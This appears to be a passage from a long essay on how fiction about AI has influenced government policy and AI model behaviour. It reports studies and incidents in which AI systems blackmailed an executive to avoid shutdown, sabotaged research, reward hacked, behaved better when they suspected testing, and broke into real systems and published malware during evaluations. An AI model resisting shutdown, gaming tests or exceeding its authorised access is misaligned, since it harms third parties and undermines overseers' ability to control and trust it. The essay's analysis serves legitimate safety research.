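One exception was a satirical *Terminator* video that Tom Malinowski, then at Human Rights Watch, made in a private capacity in January 2013 for a debate among lawyers about the weapons. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter tries to classify the video with a scheme by the political scientists Iver Neumann and Daniel Nexon. Fiction has a "determining" effect when decision-makers know too little to make sense of an issue and a story fills the gap. It has an "enabling" effect when its images make an appeal for a policy more persuasive. Carpenter doesn't say whether films caused Malinowski's opinion,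 but Malinowski knew the legal arguments well, so there wasn't much of a gap to fill. She suggests that such jokes can also keep a heated argument friendly among people who know the same films.

Fiction may have delayed the launch of the campaign against killer robots. In 2009 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, raised the issue and asked established humanitarian organisations for help. According to Carpenter, the organisations refused because they feared that people would see the whole subject as science fiction. They didn't launch the campaign until April 2013. They may have had other reasons to wait, such as the lack of any fully autonomous weapons or victims to point to.

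### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

Many experts believe that stories influence governments too. The Royal Society report on AI narratives warns of potentially significant consequences for the funding and regulation of AI. It came out of a project whose workshops brought together more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists, policymakers and others. One workshop looked for lessons in the debates about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, but the case studies drawn from it focus on non-fiction, so they provide little evidence about novels and films. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives*, a page about the project, says it had an impact on policy. If so, this shows that academics persuaded officials to think about stories, but it isn't evidence that the stories themselves influenced officials.

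*WarGames* (1983) is the best-known case of a film influencing government. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents it as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. In the film, the military has put a computer in charge of launching its missiles. A teenager breaks into the computer without realising what it is and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

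The journalist Fred Kaplan describes President Reagan's response to the film *WarGames* in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Four days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles, he told his ministers, generals and sixteen members of Congress the plot. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey replied that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Memos, working groups and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government communications and computers.

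Vessey could answer so quickly because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham had worked at the NSA and knew how deeply American and Soviet spies were getting into each other's systems. He then drafted NSDD-145, a directive that put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's computer networks and created a committee chaired by whoever held Latham's post.

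There is good evidence that officials already wanted something like this:

- In 1967 the computer scientist Willis Ware warned in a paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and roam through it.
- In 1976 a secret presidential directive, which the Federation of American Scientists describes, called for a plan to protect the privacy of everyone who used public telecommunications.
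- Under President Carter, officials learned that calls on supposedly secure government telephone lines were travelling partly by microwave, which Soviet spies could intercept. The NSA then set up a centre for computer security.
- The Departments of Defense and Commerce had been competing for control of communications security, a conflict that *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) recounts. Giving the job to the NSA settled it in Defense's favour.

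The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) opens by referring to advances in microelectronics and the rapid growth of computer services, not to hackers or films.

But officials can want a policy for years without getting it. When Ware's paper reached the chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, he begged his superior not to burden the project with a security requirement. Reagan's interest gave Latham a request from the president, which helps a great deal in a bureaucracy. Most plausibly, the film brought the decision forward, while the content of the directive came from people who had long known about the problem. A draft from before June 1983 would suggest that the directive was coming anyway, while a record of Latham asking for one earlier and being ignored would suggest that he needed the film.

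In 1980 the film's two screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked Ware whether a boy could really get into a military computer by telephone. Ware had helped design the software for the real version of that computer, and he told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a connection open. Reagan was therefore reacting partly to an expert's warning that had reached him through the film.

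Reagan asked whether someone could break into computer systems, and NSDD-145 was about keeping intruders out. Neither dealt with the part of the plot that concerns artificial minds, which is that the boy can nearly cause a war only because the military has handed the missiles to a computer. So MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* exaggerates, presumably as a joke, when it tells readers to thank the film's star for the lack of accidental nuclear wars.

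The directive didn't last long in its original form. In a newspaper article, Kaplan (2016) says Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, got a law passed that overrode it. He says this was because the NSA was already barred by law from spying on Americans, and the directive made it responsible for private computers as well as the government's. According to Kaplan, the issue then largely disappeared from high-level politics until the mid-1990s.

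Congress used the film too. A House committee watched a clip of it at a hearing in September 1983, and a 1984 House report on computer crime called its depiction of automatic dialling realistic. By the time of the hearing, the FBI had already identified a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film made it easy for members of Congress to picture a crime that was already in the news.

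### *Mission: Impossible* and *AI 2027*

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The Associated Press reported that he had watched that summer's *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is the Entity, an AI that has escaped human control and sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, he saw plenty more to worry about.

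Reed's remark leaves open whether Biden was already concerned, and the dates suggest that he was. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and Biden joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. The film opened on 12 July. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies and said that it was already developing an executive order. Work on the order had therefore begun before Biden saw the film, unless he saw it in its first nine days.

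The same report said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had learned how software can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech. These examples demonstrated real technology, and they relate to the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated material. Everything in the order can be explained without the Entity. Reagan's question came before the work on his directive, so *WarGames* may have started that work. The *Mission: Impossible* film probably made a worry Biden already had more vivid, and it gave his staff an anecdote for reporters.

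The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* partly to reach governments. Published in April 2025, it is a forecast in the form of a narrative, in which an invented company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that improve themselves and deceive the company. The story has two endings, and in one of them the AI kills everyone. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

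Douthat asked Vance whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous, and Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The American officials in *AI 2027* face the same problem, and the story's two endings depend on whether they slow down. The story may have helped Vance think about the question, but he would have known about competition with China without it. In July 2025 the administration published an action plan meant to speed up American AI development, so if the story affected Vance, its effect is hard to see in that policy.

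## Do stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Text about AI can change how an AI system behaves, as researchers have shown by training otherwise identical models on different text. It is much less clear how much of the bad behaviour in real systems comes from fiction. No published experiment has removed only the stories from a model's training data, and later stages of training can weaken or reverse the effect of text about AI.

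Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, so developers can make a chatbot by having the model continue a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. What the assistant would plausibly say next depends on how AIs tend to behave, which the model has learned from every mention of them in its training text, including manuals, news, research papers and novels. If the AIs in that text usually lie to their makers when threatened, a lie becomes a likely continuation when somebody threatens the assistant.

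*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), which the Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner posted as TurnTrout, uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that AI will turn against people partly because it learned from predictions that it would. Turner was worried about essays on AI risk as well as fiction. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he noticed that much of the misbehaviour in real models closely matches what people had already described online. That could mean that those writers were right, that researchers find only what they look for, or that the models learned from the descriptions. Turner still called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

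Models can pick up behaviour from descriptions alone. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model extra training on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they then addressed the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident with Claude 4. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had published transcripts of an experiment in which an earlier Claude deceived its trainers. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of that deceptive AI, and Anthropic thought the transcripts were the likely cause. This is one of the best real examples of the effect, but the transcripts were research records about a model with the same name rather than fiction.

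Tracing behaviour to fiction is harder. In 2023 Anthropic researchers estimated which training texts had most influenced a model's plea not to be switched off, and a passage about HAL ranked first. Turner cited this result, and a reader replied that the second-ranked text, which Turner hadn't quoted, suggested that a model would understand self-preservation even without fictional machines.

### Four models with different training text

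Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than commercial models have. They learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and their training text differed only in what it contained about AI. The first model learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus documents, written by other language models, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and either betrays people (for one model) or behaves well (for the other). The added documents made up about 1% of the total.

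The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over.

The table shows the share of misaligned answers. For the last column, the models had also gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

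| Training text | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that guessed would give the misaligned answer half the time, so the baseline model's 45% may often reflect no clear preference rather than a preference for betrayal. Guessing can't explain the fall to 9%. Having seen the answers can't fully explain it either, because the rate on the held-out questions also fell, from 40% to 6%. Those questions had the same two-answer format, so the model may have learned only that an AI in a test picks the responsible option, but even that is a general expectation about AIs.

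The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six points, and made no difference on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model that had seen those documents gave fewer misaligned answers than the baseline, 21% against 34%, which is the opposite of what a simple version of Turner's hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early on makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

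Misaligned documents did more damage when they were added late in training. Adding them only during the last 9% of training before post-training raised the rate on covered questions to 67%, and adding them only during the last 1% raised it to 74%. The rates on held-out questions rose too. After post-training, the rates were still 42% and 43%, worse than the baseline. So text about misaligned AI can make a model worse in a lasting way, but this took half a billion tokens of concentrated text. That is very different from including Ellison's story about AM among hundreds of billions of other tokens.

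The researchers trained each model only once, at roughly $35,000 per model, so we don't know how much the scores would vary by chance. A 36-point drop is very unlikely to be chance, but a six-point rise might be.

### Was it the fiction?

The filtering results don't show that fiction was the cause, because the blocklist removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines such as HAL, together about 9% of the pretraining text. The fall from 45% to 31% could have come from removing novels, safety research, news or all of them. The filtered model's answers to personality questions were also closer to random, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

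Fiction gave disappointing results when tested separately as a source of good examples. One set contained 5,219 texts, mostly very long, that added a kind AI to public-domain fiction. In one of them, Huckleberry Finn has a happy and steadfast AI companion. Another set contained 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being with a special name. Both sets did much worse than the documents about high-stakes decisions, although the model improved on the baseline when a prompt addressed it by the special name.

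Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, so a model may learn less about AI from a million words of fiction than from a million words of articles. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the articles described situations very like the test questions, such as an AI being asked to design its successor, which never happens to Huck's companion. Some of the successful documents were science fiction passages and film plots, so the topic may have mattered more than whether the text was fiction.

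### The blackmail test

The most famous case of an AI system acting like a fictional one is a test that Anthropic ran in 2025, which Palat describes in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Claude Opus 4 had access to the email of an invented company called Summit Bridge. The model read that the company was about to shut it down and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in up to 96% of runs.

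Models from other companies behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These were all simulations, and Anthropic said in *Agentic misalignment*, the original report on the test, that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested, an example of evaluation awareness.

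A quirk in one company's training is a poor explanation when models from five companies behave alike. The models had all learned from much the same internet, which is some evidence for Turner's hypothesis. But they were also in the same situation, and a model can infer from the situation alone that it can't achieve a goal after being switched off. One model that chose blackmail reasoned that decommissioning would "permanently end" its ability to serve American interests, its goal in that version of the test. HAL reasons in nearly the same way about his mission. The model could have learned this reasoning from stories like HAL's or derived it from the prompt, and the transcript would look the same either way.

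Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to find out why Claude did it. They considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded something like blackmail.
- The behaviour was a side effect of training for other skills.
- The safety training had gaps, and where it gave no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

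They concluded that the gaps were "largely responsible". Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, without tools such as an email account. It covered how to answer a rude question, but not what to do after finding a compromising secret while able to send emails on its own.

Several results support this. In a related test, in which an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the prompt called the AI Claude, and much more often when the prompt gave it another name. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, so that under another name the model acted more like AIs in general.

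The researchers then tried to change the model's picture of AIs in general. They had a language model write clearly fictional stories about an AI that follows the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, about as much text as a hundred novels, significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. When the researchers combined such stories with a large set of documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

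We can't tell from that last result how much the stories contributed, because the documents changed at the same time. In a narrower comparison, the researchers added about 12,000 stories showing good "mental health", in which a character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. This reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents they had already been using. They weren't sure whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

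So fiction helped here, although it had little effect in the work by Tice and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues used larger models, and their stories explained the character's reasons for each decision. Such reasons may be what a kindly companion in *Huckleberry Finn* lacks. Reasons also mattered in their other experiments. Training the model on examples of an AI resisting temptation lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the examples included ethical reasoning.

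### From the study to the headlines

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AIs from science fiction. This is an inference, since they didn't run the blackmail test on a model trained without science fiction, and they didn't compare the influence of novels with that of news or safety research.

The success of the good stories shows that fiction can change this behaviour, which makes it more plausible that other fiction had influenced it before. It doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work whatever the cause. Training on chats in which users ask Claude for advice about ethical dilemmas, without any stories, brought misbehaviour in the tests close to zero.

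Press reports were much more definite. In *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Leistner wrote for Euronews that Anthropic thought it had found the reason, "fictional stories online". Ars Technica published *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) two days later. Neither headline mentions the gaps in safety training, which Anthropic could have filled regardless of what was on the internet.

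Anthropic encouraged this reading. On X, it said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". "Internet text" covers far more than fiction, but a journalist could easily take it to mean stories. Palat reports that Anthropic added in the same post that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. That statement is the closest to the study's main conclusion, and many reports left it out.

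Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of blaming humanity for its own product. That criticism is fair of the post on X but not of the study, which mostly faults Anthropic's training. The Next Web (2026) took the explanation to mean that nothing mysterious had happened, since the model had simply continued a familiar story, which it could do without real goals of its own. This may be right, but it isn't very comforting, because Kyle Johnson would receive the same email either way.

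Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is less impressive for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models, which hadn't had that training. In a follow-up in summer 2026, Anthropic acknowledged the progress on blackmail but described other harmful behaviour by leading models in simulations, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

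### Does later training cancel the effect?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 that self-fulfilling misalignment is unlikely to matter much. Critics had told the group that its scenario might teach AI systems to misbehave, so it had a stake in the answer. (Tice and colleagues based the question about designing a successor on a passage from *AI 2027*.) Its main argument is that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does. Claude has learned from many stories about murderous robots and still mostly behaves like the polite assistant its developers trained it to be.

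The group also discusses an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score, for instance by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. Researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that Claude constantly reward hacks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more, a clear case of a self-fulfilling description, but the effect mostly disappeared after fairly simple post-training.

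A reader of the group's article objected that a model might still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues later gave roughly this explanation for the blackmail. It is compatible with the article's view, since Claude can be polite in ordinary chats and still act like a film villain in an unusual situation.

More recent experiments, mostly using rules and principles instead of stories, have produced mixed evidence about how robust such training is. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gave two models different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then trained both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models ended up with different values, so the documents affected what each one learned from the examples.

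Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this influence can be fragile. Their models, with up to 110 billion parameters, chose ships for trading runs. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about following an egalitarian charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the second model still endorsed the charter about as much as the first.

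Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents and stories survived further training. That seems to contradict this result, but their further training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the stories also encouraged. In the trading experiment, a few examples that conflicted with the text outweighed its effect. If that holds generally, text about AI matters most where later training gives no guidance or ambiguous guidance, and little where later training contradicts it.

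Good documents also fail to protect a model from some kinds of bad training. A model that learns to cheat at one task may start to misbehave in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating, known as reward hacking, as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent this. Tice and colleagues had no success against emergent misalignment either.

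OpenAI followed up the work of Tice and colleagues in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. When combined with OpenAI's own post-training, documents about misaligned AI improved behaviour about as much as documents about aligned AI in most settings. This fits the odd result in which the model trained on bad examples overtook the baseline. It suggests that much of the benefit comes from making a model familiar with the difference between good and bad behaviour, and that the model learns which to choose in later training. If so, a story about a treacherous machine could be useful training material. The improvement was also inconsistent when the model had to act as an agent rather than just chat, which matters because agents can take harmful actions such as sending blackmail emails.

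### Stories written for machines

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to recognise that it is a new kind of entity, which can differ from people, from earlier AIs, and from stereotypes and stories about AIs. So Claude is not supposed to assume that it resembles a film character such as HAL.

Nobody seems to have tested that passage by itself. A model can also learn the contents of its constitution without applying them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. The ship-choosing model that praised its charter while maximising profit is a more extreme example.

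According to Transformer, developers can also filter out text about misaligned AI, label it as bad so that the model learns to tell bad from good, or add stories about AIs that behave well. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents worked far better than filtering, which also discarded 9% of the training text. Filtering may still make sense for some material, such as detailed accounts of how researchers catch a misbehaving model. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model trained without those accounts would have to work out for itself how to get round security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

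Some people already write fiction for language models. Transformer mentions a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house", and a team called Hyperstition supplied Tice and colleagues with stories about well-behaved AIs. The AI Futures Project says that if bad stories make AI worse, this is good news, because a developer could train a model on a million good ones. The experiments so far suggest that the content of those stories would matter more than their number.

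Novelists can keep writing about dangerous machines, even if such stories affect how AI systems behave. The AI Futures Project calls any single new story "a drop in the ocean", and Turner says people should change how they train AI, not what they say about it. A developer worried about a particular novel can leave it out of the training data, and generating a hundred novels' worth of fiction about friendlier machines costs very little compared with training a large model.

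## Do the stories tell us anything true about AI?

Stories about AI can show that something is possible, or that a rule has a gap in it, but they give almost no evidence of how likely anything is. Writers make up the events, so even a thousand films about robot uprisings contain no observations of a real one. Real AI systems now do a few of the things that fictional machines do, such as doubting that their surroundings are real, but in rather different ways.

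### Why a film is not a precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000. He complained that more than half the time he raised the subject, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake "generalising from fictional evidence". *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003.

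In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) thinks people treat films as historical cases, even though they don't believe them. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. Yet people bring up *The Terminator* as a case of a clever AI leading to nuclear war, much as they might bring up something that happened in a fourteenth-century Italian city.

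Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. In a discussion about whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who had such a link and wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing as if the character were real. The example showed only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected to happen.

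Probability theory explains what is wrong with this. Evidence should change a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will rebel, and studios make films about rebellion with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk is real, because such films sell. Once the films exist, the person's estimate should be

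(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.90 = 10%

which is where it started. One could object that film-makers sometimes consult experts, as Kubrick consulted I. J. Good, so these films may be slightly more likely in a world where the risk is real. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9, the estimate rises to about 10.5%. It would be better to ask the experts.

Films are also a biased sample of possible futures. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom supposes that films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic. People would then overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, which he calls good-story bias. He suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and without successors. That may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining. Correcting for the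 bias doesn't necessarily mean worrying less, because Bostrom thought it would make exciting disasters seem less likely and dull ones more likely, and might even raise the total probability of disaster. His supposition may be wrong, though, since surveys have found no clear sign that science fiction fans are more afraid of AI than other people.

Stories also need details, and every added detail makes a prediction less probable, though people tend to feel that it makes the prediction more probable. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break in relations would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities,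 even though an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

Suppose an AI in a film controls a country's missiles, becomes conscious overnight, hates people, starts a nuclear war and then builds humanoid robots to kill the survivors. If each of these five things had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole plot would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The plot is still easier to picture than "people somehow lose control of an AI system", which includes this plot and every other way of losing control.

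Yudkowsky blames this partly on storytelling itself, because an author can't write "I don't know", even though characters can be ignorant. In a parody, he gives his hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. He also explains why it is a mistake to start by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Singling out a scenario as detailed as the film's might take 100 bits, enough to pick one possibility out of about 10³⁰, and after 98 bits only four are left. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find out which scenarios are worth considering, a step that people skip when they start from a film.

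His logic is sound, but his claim about psychology is less certain. He wrote that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's estimates, and wondered how much havoc a two-hour film could cause. Psychologists have since failed to replicate many well-known priming experiments, and reminding Americans of films about killer robots had no large effect on their views of autonomous weapons. A film can be worthless as evidence without misleading many people. People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who dismisses a warning as "just *The Terminator*" is still judging the risk by a film, and a disaster doesn't become less likely because a film has shown it.

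### What a story can establish

One defence of fiction is that it can work as a thought experiment. Asimov's "Reason" refutes the claim that a robot must understand what its job is for to do it perfectly, because one possible counterexample is enough, however rare such robots might be. His story about two robots who decide that they are the best human beings similarly refutes the claim that his Laws would always protect people.

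A story works as an argument about AI only if the case it describes is possible, and we can't take the author's word for that. Brown's "Answer" doesn't explain how the computer produces the lightning, so it gives a doubter no reason to believe that a computer could. Readers have to check each step themselves. Once they have, their argument no longer depends on the story, although they might never have thought of it otherwise.

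Fiction can also suggest possibilities to check. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes the novelist Chen Qiufan, who thinks speculative stories have "the capacity to serve as a warning". The article also concedes that apocalyptic stories may undermine public confidence in useful applications of AI.

Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of using other people's imaginations is that people stop using their own. His example is the Borg, the cold, half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*. When someone mentions linking brains to computers, people wonder whether the future will contain Borg and forget to ask how anyone knows the link would make people less kind.

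The experiment with stories about healthcare AI suggests otherwise, since people who read one named a wider range of harms. But researchers wrote those stories to help people think about harm, and a famous film may well have a different effect. Nearly everyone has already thought of the possibility in *The Terminator*, so mentioning the film doesn't give them a new harm to consider.

### Stories as metaphors

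Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, doubts that we should look to these stories for advice about technology. In *Terminator won't save us*, an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, she argues that the stories are about people. She reads *The Terminator* as expressing a wish for a saviour and *Ex Machina* as a feminist story of emancipation. In *Battlestar Galactica*, where anyone could be an android without knowing it, the androids blur the line between friend and enemy. She says a fictional AI has to be almighty, magical or mystical to serve such stories, and real AI is none of these.

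A fictional AI can also represent an institution that nobody can hold to account. Hermann (2024) points out in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* that people run the world government in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, but an AI called Indra runs it in the 2020 television version. She is quite sure that a new film of Kafka's *The Trial* would turn the court into an inscrutable AI system.

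According to *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence*, a film whose hero overcomes his prejudice against household robots doesn't encourage us to think about future robots at all, because the robots represent underprivileged people. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) argues that reading fiction literally is damaging the world, and traces the idea that AI is an existential risk to fiction that has become myth.

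This is a good reason not to use the films as forecasts, but it doesn't show that the risk is imaginary. Whether people can lose control of an AI system depends on the system, and we can't find that out by interpreting a film. If a film turned Kafka's court into a computer, it would still be about bureaucracy, but a real court could still buy software that nobody can question.

Hermann also worries that fictional robots distract people from harm that AI already does. Her example is American crime-prediction software, which learns from past police records and so directs attention to the same groups the police focused on before, mostly Black Americans. There is less evidence for the distraction than for the harm, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe didn't reduce concern about present harms. Hermann wrote the article before ChatGPT came out, when it was easier to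 contrast real AI, a technical tool, with an uncontrollable force. That contrast is less clear for systems that can act for days without anyone directing them.

### Real systems that doubt their surroundings

In fiction, a machine that suspects its world is fake is usually right. Real language models that suspect this are often right too, because developers constantly test them, often in scenarios with invented companies and people. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. It matters because a model that behaved well only during tests would pass them all and still be dangerous.

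In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which came from tests. Given a random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

Asking a model whether it is being tested gives it a hint, because it may not have considered the possibility otherwise. In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau discusses models that raise the possibility unprompted. He knew of no case in which a model had done this with inputs that weren't obviously fake, though he suspected that some existed. He also says that models sometimes mistake a real situation for a simulation and sometimes fail to recognize a realistic simulation.

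Models' unprompted remarks about being tested became a practical problem for testers. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. In early 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude Opus 4.6 did this so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments.

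Believing that a situation is real seems to affect how a model behaves. In one version of the blackmail test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and about 7% of those where it said it was a test. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which answer the model gave. A convincing run may have led it both to believe the scenario and to act on it.

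Incidents in 2026 show what models do when some of their surroundings are real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, couldn't reach it, and broke into a real website with the same name. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public collection of code, treating this as part of a simulation.

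Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the software on a real public site would be an actual attack, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the date was in 2026. The organisations and the date were both real. Presumably 2026 looked wrong because the model had learned mostly from older text. When automated scanners installed the software, the model took them for scripted actors in the test.

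QT-1 explains away the view through the telescope in much the same way. Mythos 5 was also in a worse position than Data on the simulated ship, because a language model has no memory of an ordinary day to compare its situation with. It was right that it was in a test, but it wrongly assumed that everything it could reach was part of the test.

Its suspicion was reasonable, but its certainty wasn't. Suppose 99 of every 100 tasks that a model gets during development are simulated, and that 20% of the simulated tasks and 80% of the real ones look real. When a task looks real, the probability that it is real is

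(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 99) = 0.8 / 20.6 ≈ 4%

If attacking a real system does 100 times as much harm as completing the task does good, even a 4% chance that the system is real makes the expected harm about four times the expected benefit. The model should therefore have held back, even though it thought it was probably in a simulation. The bomb in *Dark Star* makes the same mistake when it detonates without allowing for the chance that the outside world is real.

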